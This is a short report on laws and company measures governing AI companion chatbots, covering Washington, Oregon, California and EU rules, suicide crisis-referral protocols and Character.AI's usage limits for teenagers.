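Washington's law on AI companion chatbots covers adults as well as children and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). Oregon passed a similar law in March 2026. Both laws require companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring users to crisis services, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required companies to make sure people know when they are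 talking to an AI system.

In late 2024, Character.AI introduced a reminder for all users after an hour of chatting and a link to a suicide prevention line that would appear when a conversation touched on self-harm or suicide, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. The company may have changed these measures since. It set a firm time limit only for under-18s, initially two hours a day, in the weeks before it stopped them from chatting, Fortune (2025) reported.

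From July 2027, companies covered by California's law must report each year how many crisis referrals they have made. The companies won't have to report whether anyone who received a referral went on to get help.
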